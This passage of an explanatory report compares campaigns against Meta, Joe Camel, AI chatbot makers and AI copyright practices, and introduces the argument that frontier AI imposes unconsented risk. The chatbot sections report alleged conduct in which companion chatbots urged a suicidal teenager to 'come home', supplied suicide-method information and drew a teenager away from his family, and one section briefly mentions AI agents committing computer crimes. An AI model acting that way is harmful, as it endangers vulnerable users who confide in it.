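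A committee of the National Academies of Sciences concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Social media could still seriously harm some users even if its average effect is small. The Los Angeles jury had to decide only whether the platforms had harmed K.G.M., so its verdict doesn't settle the argument between Haidt and Odgers. Meta's reply to the verdict, that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", doesn't settle it either.

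### Why the results were limited

Scientific doubt is a poor explanation for the deadlock in Congress. The Senate voted 91 to 3 for KOSA, so most senators were evidently convinced there was a problem. Scientific doubt matters more in court. When the Supreme Court struck down California's limits on violent video games in 2011, it said studies showing a correlation were not enough to justify restricting speech. Some judges have applied the same reasoning to state laws on social media.

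Speech law is probably the biggest difference from tobacco, because a feed consists of what people say to each other. Many of KOSA's opponents are civil liberties groups that are also critical of Meta. They fear that a duty of care would lead platforms to protect themselves by removing lawful posts about subjects such as sexuality or eating disorders. On Techdirt, Joe Mullin made a related objection to the House package. He argued that many companies would respond to different age rules for different services by checking every user's age.

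This also makes it hard to judge the effect of lobbying. Meta spent about $20 million on federal lobbying in 2021 and about $24 million in 2024. A photograph published by Roll Call shows Zuckerberg leaving a meeting in the Senate majority leader's office in the Capitol on March 26, 2026, the day after the Los Angeles verdict. Spending and meetings show that a company is trying to influence Congress, but not whether it succeeds. KOSA might have stalled over free speech even without Meta's lobbying.

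Most users get something from social media that smokers don't get from cigarettes. In Pew's latest survey, 74 percent of teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to their friends. But users may also feel trapped. In 2023, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American college students would need an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks, but would pay an average of $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to give it up. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $10. College students aren't children, but the result suggests that people can dislike a product and still use it because their friends do. If so, persuading them one at a time that the company is a villain would change little, and a minimum age for everyone might work better.

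### What the verdicts mean for the frame

The 2026 cases suggest that the tobacco comparison was less of a failure in the United States than it seemed at the end of 2025, when critics had repeated it for four years and the companies had more users and more money. The cases brought in billions of dollars and forced changes to the design of Instagram and Facebook that Congress had not been able to agree on. The states' lawsuit also goes back to the leak, because their investigation followed the newspaper reports of 2021.

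It is harder to judge how much the comparison itself contributed. The juries saw internal documents and heard from former employees, and that evidence might have persuaded them without any mention of tobacco. The comparison may have mattered more to the lawyers, who already knew from the cigarette cases that states could sue over deception and force companies to hand over their files. The gains are also not secure. Appeals courts could overturn the March verdicts by deciding that Section 230 covers design after all, and the Oakland settlement includes no jury finding.

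The frame is still applied mostly to one company, Meta. Law360's *Zuckerberg Can't Be Trusted On Kids' Safety Online, Jury Told* reports that a whistleblower testified in Oakland, "You just cannot trust Mark Zuckerberg with kids". Such testimony damages Meta but lets a competitor claim to be different. When the settlement was announced, Washington, D.C., Attorney General Brian Schwalb tried to widen the charge, saying that the harms were widespread across the tech industry and that Meta "will not be the last", according to News From The States.

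### The lesson AI's critics draw

Many people who want to regulate AI cite social media as a warning against waiting too long. In 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who had campaigned against addictive design at the Center for Humane Technology, called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI, because algorithms choose what users see. They argued that humanity had lost that encounter and should not let companies release more powerful systems in the same way. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Congress had not acted on social media when it should have and had to act on AI before the risks became real. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies that watchdogs had learned from being too slow to protect children from social media.

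Some of the same officials and lawyers now work on both social media and AI chatbots. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that the Senate subcommittee that held a November 2026 hearing on the gaming platform Roblox has also investigated AI chatbots. The Senate committee that approved KOSA in August advanced bills on chatbots the same day. Lawyers who sued social media companies over the design of their platforms have brought similar cases against chatbot companies.

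The history partly supports acting early, since a product is easier to regulate before billions of people depend on it. But the cases against Meta succeeded with evidence that took years to appear, such as leaked research and accounts from former employees and from young adults who could describe what had happened to them. Officials who act on AI before the harm is widespread will have less of that evidence. Companies may also have learned from Haugen's leak to put less in writing.

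## Harm to children, from Joe Camel to companion chatbots

A company accused of harming its customers can reply that adults know the risks and make their own choices. This defense fails when the customer is a child, because few people think a child can weigh a distant or unfamiliar danger. In the 1990s, American officials used the argument that children can't judge such risks against Joe Camel, a cartoon character that advertised cigarettes. Since 2024, parents have made the same argument against AI chatbot companies, after teenagers who had confided in chatbots died by suicide.

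### Why free choice is no defense

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can call a business practice unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Adults can avoid the harms of smoking by not smoking, but in its case against Joe Camel, the FTC argued that children could not reasonably avoid them because they do not adequately understand illnesses that develop over decades.

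The law also supported this view. According to the FTC's 1997 complaint, most states had banned cigarette sales to people under 18 since at least 1988, so a company could hardly defend a 14-year-old's right to choose cigarettes.

A company accused of harming children can still argue that it never aimed at children, that its product did not cause the harm, or that parents should have stepped in. Chatbot makers are in a somewhat stronger position than cigarette makers, because teenagers may legally use most chatbots and many use them for homework.

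### The studies of Joe Camel

R.J. Reynolds introduced Joe Camel, also known as Old Joe, to American advertising in the late 1980s. In December 1991 the Journal of the American Medical Association published three studies of cigarette advertising and young people.

The most famous study was *Brand Logo Recognition by Children Aged 3 to 6 Years*, by Fischer, Schwartz and colleagues (1991). They asked 229 children at ten preschools in Georgia to match 22 logos to pictures of 12 products. A child who guessed would have been right about 8 percent of the time. Old Joe's face contained no hint of smoking, yet 30 percent of three-year-olds and 91 percent of six-year-olds matched it to a cigarette. The six-year-olds matched Old Joe correctly about as often as they matched the Disney Channel's logo, a silhouette of Mickey Mouse. Children from homes without smokers recognized the cigarette logos just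 as well as children from homes with smokers.

In the second study, *RJR Nabisco's cartoon camel promotes camel cigarettes to children* (1991), DiFranza and colleagues compared high school students in five regions with adults in Massachusetts. About 94 percent of the students could name the brand that Old Joe advertised, compared with 58 percent of the adults. The study also reported that Camel's share of the illegal cigarette market among minors had risen from 0.5 to 32.8 percent.

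The industry had a good answer to the first study. The Tobacco Institute said that recognizing a character "does not automatically translate into purchase of the product", according to Deseret News' *camel logo recognized by kids of all ages* (1991). Fischer and colleagues had themselves written that their results could not predict how many of the children would smoke. James Johnston, the chief executive of Reynolds, later compared Joe Camel to Snoopy, who appeared in life insurance ads that nobody accused of targeting children.

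Johnston also said that the first study had only 23 subjects. Fischer, who led the study, calls this false in *Science and Subpoenas* (1996). But the study had only 23 six-year-olds, so its most quoted result, that six-year-olds knew Old Joe as well as Mickey Mouse, came from 21 correct answers.

Reynolds also went after the researchers. It demanded Fischer's files, including the preschoolers' names and telephone numbers, but a Georgia court refused the demand. It obtained a letter from DiFranza proposing a project that would produce "a couple of smoking guns to bring to the national media", and called the letter proof of bias and fraud. DiFranza's university investigated and cleared him of misconduct.

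The letter is a reason to check DiFranza's numbers, not to dismiss them. An FTC official later said that Camel's share of the underage market rose from under 3 percent in 1987 to between 13 and 16 percent by 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Joe Camel' Ads Illegally Target Youths, FTC Says*. That increase is still large, but less than half the size of the one DiFranza reported. Neither increase shows that the cartoon made more children smoke, since some of Camel's new customers might otherwise have smoked Marlboro.

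### The FTC's complaint and the end of the campaign

This gap in the evidence nearly kept the government from bringing a case. In 1994 the FTC decided that it did not have enough evidence to act. It reopened the question after members of Congress petitioned it, and on May 28, 1997, it voted three to two to charge Reynolds with unfair advertising. One of the dissenters, Roscoe Starek, wrote that concern for children's health was no substitute for evidence that the advertisements caused children to smoke. The other, Mary Azcuenaga (1997), wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Mary L. Azcuenaga* that the charges seemed intuitively true but that intuition was not enough.

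The evidence about Reynolds's intentions was stronger. The FTC said that by 1984 some employees had identified a need to attract younger smokers. A California lawsuit over Joe Camel later brought out internal documents, which the plaintiff's lawyers examined in *A Review of R.J. Reynolds' Internal Documents* (Coughlin and Janecek, 1998). They concluded that the company had been desperate to compete with Marlboro for customers aged 14 to 24. The lawyers were not neutral, but a target market that starts at 14 is hard to reconcile with the Tobacco Institute's statement that "we don't want kids for customers".

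Reynolds promised to fight the FTC's charge, then announced in July 1997 that it would drop the character from its American advertising. The FTC was only partly responsible. Cigarette companies had already offered to give up Joe Camel in settlement talks with the states, as The Spokesman-Review's *Ftc Moves To Snuff Out Joe Camel* reported at the time. The national settlement of 1998 banned cartoons from cigarette advertising. The FTC then dropped its case, and no judge ever ruled on whether Joe Camel had caused children to smoke.

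### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Character.AI is an app for talking to companion chatbots, AI programs that play a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, used it for months before he died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the company's technology.

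Garcia alleged that Character.AI had designed its chatbots to seem human and offered them to children without adequate safeguards. According to the lawsuit, her son became dependent on a chatbot that was based on a *Game of Thrones* character and had sexual conversations with him. He told it about his suicidal thoughts, but the app did not alert anyone. In their last exchange, the chatbot urged him to "come home".

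Character.AI said it was heartbroken and announced new safety features, including a pop-up that directs users to a crisis line. In court it argued that the Constitution protects a chatbot's words as speech. Google said it had not built or managed the app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the lawsuit go ahead, writing that she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage.

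Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations in November 2025. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlement means no jury will decide whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

### Adam Raine and OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

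The parents alleged that ChatGPT had become their son's closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family, given him information about suicide methods and offered to help write a note. They also accused OpenAI of rushing the model to market. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened.

OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and it added parental controls in September 2025. In a court filing that November, it denied causing the death, saying that ChatGPT had urged Raine more than 100 times to seek help and that he had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT. It also said that he had broken its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's permission and forbid users from bypassing the safeguards. This last argument puts responsibility on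 a 16-year-old user, as tobacco companies put it on smokers.

The legal outcome is still open. By December 2026, courts had coordinated 33 lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco, where the Raines filed theirs, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newer plaintiffs is the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

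Records of these conversations show what the chatbot told a particular child, which is more direct evidence than researchers had about Joe Camel. It is much harder to show what would have happened without the chatbot. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. In a group that large, some people would die by suicide even if chatbots did not make things worse, and chatbots may have helped others. A jury, however, has to decide only what happened to the person in the case it is hearing.

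### Character.AI's bankruptcy and sale

Character.AI, which investors had valued at $1 billion in 2023, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. The company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) emphasizes how much cash the company was losing. The lawsuits against it probably made it harder to find new investors, but a profitable company might have survived them.

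On December 2 the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the app at auction. Its bid was worth over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million and the number of user accounts at 21 million. Disney will pay another $20 million, mainly for a license to some of the company's intellectual property.

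The buyer, which plans to keep the app running, will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18 but will get adults' chat histories. Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia had asked for nine conditions on the use of such data, but the draft sale contract included none of them, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. A court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8.

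### Who responds to the charge

In December 2025 the research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights surveyed a representative sample of British adults for *UK Compass*. Sixty-five percent of women and 51 percent of men were concerned that AI would threaten children's safety, the largest gap between women and men on any risk in the survey.

Parents of children under 18 were slightly less concerned than non-parents (38 percent versus 41 percent). Both figures are lower than those for men and women, presumably because they count only people with stronger concerns. The difference between parents and non-parents is about the size of the survey's margin of error, so it is safer to say that parents were no more worried than non-parents, which is still surprising for a charge about harm to children.

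The researchers suggest that parents have seen their children use AI productively. Seventy-five percent of parents had used AI themselves, compared with 53 percent of non-parents. Age may also explain some of it, since people aged 35 to 44, many of whom have children at home, were less concerned about AI in general than younger or older people. The researchers think the most receptive audience may be women over 55 whose children have grown up.

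News of a particular child's death can reach people who otherwise pay little attention to AI policy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several years of prominent warnings about human extinction, then rose in late August 2025, when the press covered the Raine lawsuit. The researchers argue that people can easily imagine losing a child but have no experience to compare with an AI takeover. They add that such a vivid story can make these deaths seem more common than they are. Searches measure curiosity rather than support, and the researchers have a stake in finding a story that works because they want to mobilize the public.

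The plaintiffs' lawyers understand the appeal of this frame. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents the Habib family, opened a press release in October 2026 by complaining that, since OpenAI may speak with children, "I can no longer talk to mine." That one sentence identifies a villain, a victim and a wrong, and implies that the remedy is to stop OpenAI from talking to children.

### Laws on companion chatbots

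Megan Garcia and Adam Raine's father, Matthew, testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. States were already acting. These are two of the first laws on companion chatbots and two stricter bills:

| Measure | Status | Whom it protects | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | Users of all ages | A procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, and regular reminders that the companion is not human |
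| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | All users, with extra rules for minors | A suicide prevention procedure. For known minors, reminders to take breaks and limits on sexual content. Injured users can sue. |
| California's AB 1064 | Vetoed in October 2025 | Minors | No companion chatbots for children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other harms |
| The federal GUARD Act, as introduced in October 2025 | Pending | Mainly minors | A ban on AI companions for minors, with age checks for every user |

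California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 on the same day. He said AB 1064 was so broad that it might keep minors from using chatbots at all. Technology trade groups had lobbied against the bill.

### Whether rules for children keep out wider rules

*UK Compass* warns campaigners against relying too much on this charge. If protecting children becomes the only acceptable reason to regulate AI, politicians may stop at age checks and content filters. These would do nothing about copyright, workers or the power of the companies, and would leave the companies' business with adults unchanged. The warning is the researchers' interpretation, not a survey finding.

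The history of tobacco gives them some support. Reynolds dropped its cartoon but kept selling Camels. *Tobacco in Australia* describes how cigarette companies sponsored programs against underage smoking to forestall government rules and present smoking as an "adult choice". In 1973, an official at British American Tobacco called the Hong Kong industry's plan to withdraw its advertisements from children's television hours "a phony way of showing sincerity".

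Something similar could happen with chatbots. In October 2025 Altman said that once OpenAI could check ages more fully, it would "treat adult users like adults" and allow them erotic conversations. OpenAI later postponed the plan, but it shows how an age check can protect children and also give a company a reason to loosen its rules for adults. Character.AI's sale is similar, since it leaves out the children's accounts and the business continues with adults.

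The warning does not exactly match the laws in force. Neither New York's law nor SB 243 requires companies to check every user's age, and both protect adults as well as children. The warning is more accurate about the business itself. An early version of SB 243 would have restricted rewards and other features that encourage people to keep chatting, which are central to a companion app, but legislators removed that part before the bill passed.

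The trade groups' opposition to AB 1064 also suggests that some rules to protect children threaten the companies. A ban that depends on what a chatbot could foreseeably do would force them to change their models or lose their young users. Companies would have had less reason to fight a bill that required only a pop-up message.

Campaigners who favor starting with children can reply that such rules often lead to broader ones. In 1995 David Kessler, the head of the Food and Drug Administration, called smoking a "pediatric disease" because most smokers start young. His agency used this argument to claim authority over cigarettes in 1996. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given it that authority, but the argument about children helped lead to a 2009 law that did, and that law covers the contents of all cigarettes, including those smoked by adults.

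There are early signs of the same movement with AI. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom also signed a law that stops companies from escaping liability for harm to anyone, child or adult, by arguing that their AI acted on its own. The British public also seems to want rules that go beyond protecting children. In *UK Compass*, 67 percent wanted tighter limits on children's use of AI, while 78 percent wanted the government to be able to investigate, audit and halt risky systems.

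The clearest example is a group of lawsuits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. The complaints center on children and their parents, as did the cases against Meta. But *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also accuse the company of giving dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, testing its models too little before release, and breaking a promise to spend more computing power on safety research. The complaints also cover AI agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests such agents. The courts have yet to rule, and judges may let the claims about children go forward while dismissing the rest.

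## AI companies as thieves of creative work

Writers, artists and musicians accuse AI companies of stealing the work they use to train their models. In one respect this charge is easier to prove than the charges about harm to children, because the companies mostly admit that they copied the work, though they deny that doing so was wrong. *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) counts 97 lawsuits that copyright owners had brought against AI companies in the United States by March 27, 2026. In the best-known case, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for downloading pirated books.

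### How companies train models on copied work

To build a language model, a developer first collects billions of web pages, as well as books, articles and computer code. Some of this material comes from programs that save copies of public websites, some from printed books that the developer buys and scans, and some from pirate libraries. The developer stores the copies, removes duplicates and junk, and converts the text into numbers that stand for words or parts of words.

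A language model learns by predicting the next word in a passage, an enormous number of times. Software compares each prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right word more likely next time. Image models usually learn to remove random speckle that software has added to captioned pictures. After enough pictures, the model can start from pure speckle and produce a new picture to fit a caption. Music generators apply similar methods to recordings.

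The finished model's parameters can preserve some passages from books or songs, especially ones that appeared many times in the training data, although the model does not store the works as files. Users can sometimes get it to reproduce these passages almost word for word.

Copying can happen when a company collects creative work, when it trains a model and when the model produces output. The US Justice Department acknowledged in a 2026 court filing, published as The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), that each stage may raise different legal questions. People who argue about whether AI companies are thieves are often talking about different stages.

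### Theft, learning or fair use

Creators complain that AI companies use their work without permission or payment to build products that compete with them. An illustrator may lose years of commissions to a model trained partly on their own pictures, whereas each pirated download of a novel costs the author at most one sale.

The companies answer that a model learns from books much as a person does. They also rely on fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some uses of protected work without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market. A use is more likely to qualify if it is "transformative", which roughly means it adds something new or serves a different purpose. OpenAI lists benefits to science and health care in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* and accuses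 the newspaper of hindering them for its own gain.

Some frequent critics of AI companies agree with them about training on creative work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warns that attacking such training threatens everyone's freedom to learn from existing works.

Comparing a model to a student is reasonable insofar as the model learns facts, grammar and style, which copyright does not protect. The comparison is much weaker for the collection of training data, because a student can learn to write from library books without copying them, and a student who steals books still owes for them. It also leaves out scale, since no student can write thousands of novels a day.

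### The creators' campaigns

The creators' language has become harsher. In October 2024, thousands of them signed a one-sentence statement that called the "unlicensed use" of their work for AI training a major and unjust threat to their livelihoods but did not mention theft. Fortune (2024) named Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA, Thom Yorke of Radiohead and the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro among the signatories.

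Britain's creative industries launched "Make It Fair" on February 25, 2025, the last day of a government consultation on copyright. The government's preferred plan would have let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Seven national papers, the Daily Express, Daily Mail, Mirror, Daily Star, i, Sun and Times, printed special covers against the plan, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK newspapers launch campaign against AI copyright plans* (2025). FOCAL International's press release *Make It Fair* called the companies' behavior "content theft". Owen Meredith, who heads the newspapers' trade association, cast the government as a villain too, saying its plan would "essentially make it legal to steal content", according to The Media Leader's *UK creative industries call on government to make it fair* (2025).

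The House of Lords then voted several times to make AI companies reveal which works they had used. The government resisted, and Parliament passed the data bill in June 2025 without that rule. By early 2026 ministers had backed away from the opt-out plan.

The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of artists and media organizations, launched the American campaign "Stealing Isn't Innovation" on January 22, 2026. PetaPixel's *Hollywood Stars and Visual Artists Kickstart Anti-AI Campaign* (2026) reported more than 700 signatories, including Scarlett Johansson, Cate Blanchett and R.E.M. According to the Authors Guild, the novelists Jonathan Franzen, George Saunders and Jodi Picoult also signed. Their statement called the companies' conduct "un-American" and "theft on a grand scale". "Un-American" is a useful charge against an industry that presents itself as the country's champion in a technological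 race.

Famous names get a campaign into the newspapers, but they are odd examples of victims because someone like Johansson has much less to fear from an image generator than an unknown illustrator does.

### The ruling in Bartz v. Anthropic

In 2024 the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites, and had also bought and scanned millions of printed books. Judge William Alsup treated the downloading and the scanning separately in his *Order on Fair Use* (June 23, 2025).

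Alsup ruled that training Claude on the authors' books was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". He also allowed Anthropic to scan paper books it owned, because the scans only replaced those copies with more convenient digital ones (Sookman, 2025, *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use*). But he ruled that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library out of pirated copies.

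In a passage reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), Alsup went further and called piracy of otherwise available books "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if a company immediately trains on them and then deletes them. He added that he did not need this rule to decide the case, because Anthropic had kept pirated books even after deciding never to train on them again.

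Under this ruling, a company could buy a used copy of every book, train on them all, and owe the authors nothing. But most of the campaigns object to training without a license, no matter how the company got its copy.

### The $1.5 billion settlement

Anthropic settled in August 2025, before a trial over the pirated copies. It had good reason to settle, because American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone willfully infringes. The settlement covers 482,460 works, so damages could in theory have reached about $72 billion.

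The Anthropic settlement pays about $3,000 a work before legal costs. That is four times the usual legal minimum of $750, according to the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), which Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued on July 20. By April, authors and publishers had claimed 91 percent of the works, and the owners of only 1,802 works had opted out. Several objectors have since appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

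The settlement pays for much less than the campaigns complain about. Copyright owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying and training but kept any claims about what Claude produces and about anything Anthropic did from August 25, 2025 onward. Anthropic has to destroy the pirated files, but it can keep the models. Books qualified only if someone had registered them with the US Copyright Office in time, so many authors whose books Anthropic downloaded will get nothing. The campaigns present artists as the victims, but the legal claims belong to whoever owns the copyright, so publishers share the money too.

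### Later rulings in the United States, Britain and Germany

Because the parties settled, the Anthropic case sets no precedent that other courts must follow. These are the other main rulings so far:

| Case | Ruling |
| --- | --- |
| Kadrey v. Meta, San Francisco, June 2025 | Training on the authors' books was fair use, because they had not shown that it damaged the market for them |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI, London, November 2025 | An image model that does not store pictures is not an infringing copy of them |
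| GEMA v. OpenAI, Munich, November 2025 | OpenAI infringed copyright because its models had memorized German song lyrics and could reproduce them |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence, Philadelphia appeals court, September 2026 | Using a rival's legal summaries to train a competing search tool was not fair use |

The Meta ruling came two days after Alsup's and was less of a victory for the industry than it looks. Judge Vince Chhabria warned that AI training would not be fair use "in many circumstances", because models could flood the market with competing work. Alsup had dismissed that worry, likening it to a complaint that "training schoolchildren to write well" creates competition, as PYMNTS reported. Contreras (2026), a law professor's summary of the cases, attributes Meta's win to poor work by the plaintiffs' lawyers. If so, authors with better evidence of lost sales could win before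 the same judge.

The Philadelphia decision was the first by an American appeals court on AI training. Ross had used summaries written by editors at Westlaw, a Thomson Reuters service, to train a search tool for lawyers. The court called this "no more than an ordinary copyright case", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled* (2026). In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026), who speaks for copyright owners, expects the reasoning to spread. But Ross's tool pointed lawyers to existing court opinions and did not write anything new, a difference the judges stressed, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Their reasoning probably helps a newspaper suing over a chatbot that summarizes the news more than it helps a novelist, because the newspaper can point to a direct competitor.

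The London and Munich courts considered whether a trained model is itself a copy. The London judge ruled that it is not, although Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. The Munich court had stronger evidence that the lyrics of nine songs were in the model, because simple requests had made ChatGPT reproduce them. Europe also has no general fair use rule. The Next Web's *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers’ copyright fight* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act requires companies that sell models there to follow European copyright rules, wherever they train them.

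American officials disagree about whether training AI on copyrighted work is lawful. In May 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that some commercial training goes beyond fair use, especially when a company gets the works illegally. President Trump dismissed the head of the office a day later. On September 1, 2026, his Justice Department told the court hearing The New York Times's case against OpenAI that training on copyrighted text is lawful. Music Business Worldwide's *Donald Trump's administration just sided with OpenAI* describes this as apparently the first federal intervention in such a case. The judge does not have to follow the department's view. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that American courts had not settled the question as of November 5, 2026.

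### Where the law supports the word "theft"

Strictly speaking, copyright infringement is not theft. The US Supreme Court drew this distinction in 1985, when it overturned a bootlegger's conviction for transporting stolen property. Copying a song doesn't deprive the owner of it, as stealing a car does, but it takes away some of the owner's control over the song, and perhaps some income.

In everyday speech, many people call piracy stealing, and the film industry encouraged this for years with advertisements comparing illegal downloads to stealing a car. Judge Alsup also used the word when he wrote that Anthropic could not escape liability for stealing a book by buying a copy later.

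The word "theft" therefore best fits companies that took books from pirate libraries. It is least apt for a company that bought its copies and whose model never reproduces them, since the two San Francisco judges ruled for the companies on training. Most web pages fall in between, because their owners put them online for anyone to read but did not agree to let a company copy them for a commercial product. A model that reproduces a song's lyrics may infringe copyright however the company obtained them, but "theft" is a strange word for output that the company tried to prevent.

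Campaigners have a reason to ignore these distinctions. "They stole our work" identifies a villain, a victim and a wrong without any explanation of fair use. But this stronger claim will be harder to defend if higher courts decide that training is lawful.

### What the British public thinks

*UK Compass* asked British adults in December 2025 whether they preferred the view that AI companies need lawful access to copyrighted material to keep the country competitive or the view that creators should have to give explicit permission and receive compensation. Seventy percent preferred restrictions on the use of copyrighted or public data, 17 percent preferred access and 14 percent were unsure. Thirty-six percent strongly preferred restrictions, and 3 percent strongly preferred access.

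Support for copyright restrictions was about as high as support for tighter limits on children's use of AI. Black, Asian and other ethnic minority respondents were 10 to 14 percentage points more permissive on this and most of the other choices.

The question combined permission with payment, so the answers do not show whether people would accept training without permission if the companies paid. It also did not measure how much people care, and someone may side with authors when a pollster asks but never think about the matter again. *UK Compass* concludes that fewer than one in five people support the government's opt-out plan, but the question did not describe an opt-out.

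The government's consultation produced a more extreme result. About 88 percent of online respondents wanted to require AI companies to get a license in every case, and 3 percent chose the government's plan. But respondents were self-selected, and creators' organizations had urged their members to take part.

### What payment would settle

The theft charge is unusually easy to settle because money can compensate an author for a copied book, while it cannot undo a child's death. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 per book for three years of training rights, with half going to the author. The New York Times licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025 while it was suing OpenAI. Universal Music and Warner Music sued the song generator Udio in 2024, then settled and agreed to work with it on a licensed service.

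Such deals need not slow AI down. Anthropic raised $13 billion from investors in the same week it announced its $1.5 billion settlement. The signers of "Stealing Isn't Innovation" did not ask for a slowdown either. According to Complete Music Update (2026), they praise companies that buy licenses and say "it is possible to have it all", meaning both rapid progress in AI and respect for creators' rights. That outcome would do little for people who fear superintelligence.

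A court could still impose a harsher remedy. The New York Times asked the court to order the destruction of OpenAI models trained on its articles, and damages near the legal maximum could ruin a company. The Justice Department argues that even ordinary license fees would hamper innovation, and that perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford them. It was arguing for OpenAI's side, but its point about competition is plausible. A remedy that Google could easily afford but that shut out start-ups would help the big technology companies the campaign opposes.

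Some campaigners value the charge of theft because of the people it brings in. *UK Compass* warns against relying on children's safety alone and recommends a broader agenda that includes copyright. Copyright attracts people who rarely cooperate. The signatories in Hypebot's list include the country singers Jason Aldean, a Trump supporter, and Jason Isbell, who has campaigned for Democrats. Both the conservative Daily Mail and the left-leaning Mirror ran the "Make It Fair" covers. In July 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley held a hearing titled "Too Big to Prosecute?" on AI companies' mass copying, as IAPP's *Fair use or free ride* recounts.

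There is little evidence that people who join over copyright go on to support other limits on AI. The issue also drives away some possible allies, such as EFF. Copyright owners who sign licenses start to earn money from the industry they accused, which gives them a reason to leave, though they do not always do so. News Corp, which owns The Sun and The Times, licensed its journalism to OpenAI in May 2024, but both papers still printed the "Make It Fair" cover nine months later.

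## AI companies as imposing risk on humanity without consent

Critics accuse frontier AI developers of creating a chance of catastrophe for billions of people who have not agreed to it. Nobody can opt out of an AI system that might kill everyone, not even people who have never used a computer, whereas a novelist can refuse to license a book and parents can try to keep a child away from a chatbot. Because the catastrophe has not happened, these critics have no victims to show the public and rely instead on statements by the companies' own leaders and researchers that it could happen.

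### The argument from consent

Spelled out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies that are trying to build superintelligence say that it poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.
2. Everyone on Earth bears that risk.
3. Nobody has asked them whether they accept it.
4. It is wrong to impose a grave risk on people without their consent.
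5. So the companies are doing wrong, and should stop until people have agreed.

In February 2026, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" and called this a dereliction of duty, according to Fortune (2026). Russell blames governments at least as much as companies. NDTV's *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher* reports his view that the heads of the biggest AI companies understand the danger, but that only world leaders acting together can stop the race.

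Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville has argued in interviews that people cannot meaningfully consent to an AI when nobody can tell them what it will do. In an essay for the magazine Nautilus, he and a co-author argue that nobody could control a superintelligent AI without being able to explain and predict its choices, which researchers cannot reliably do even for today's systems.

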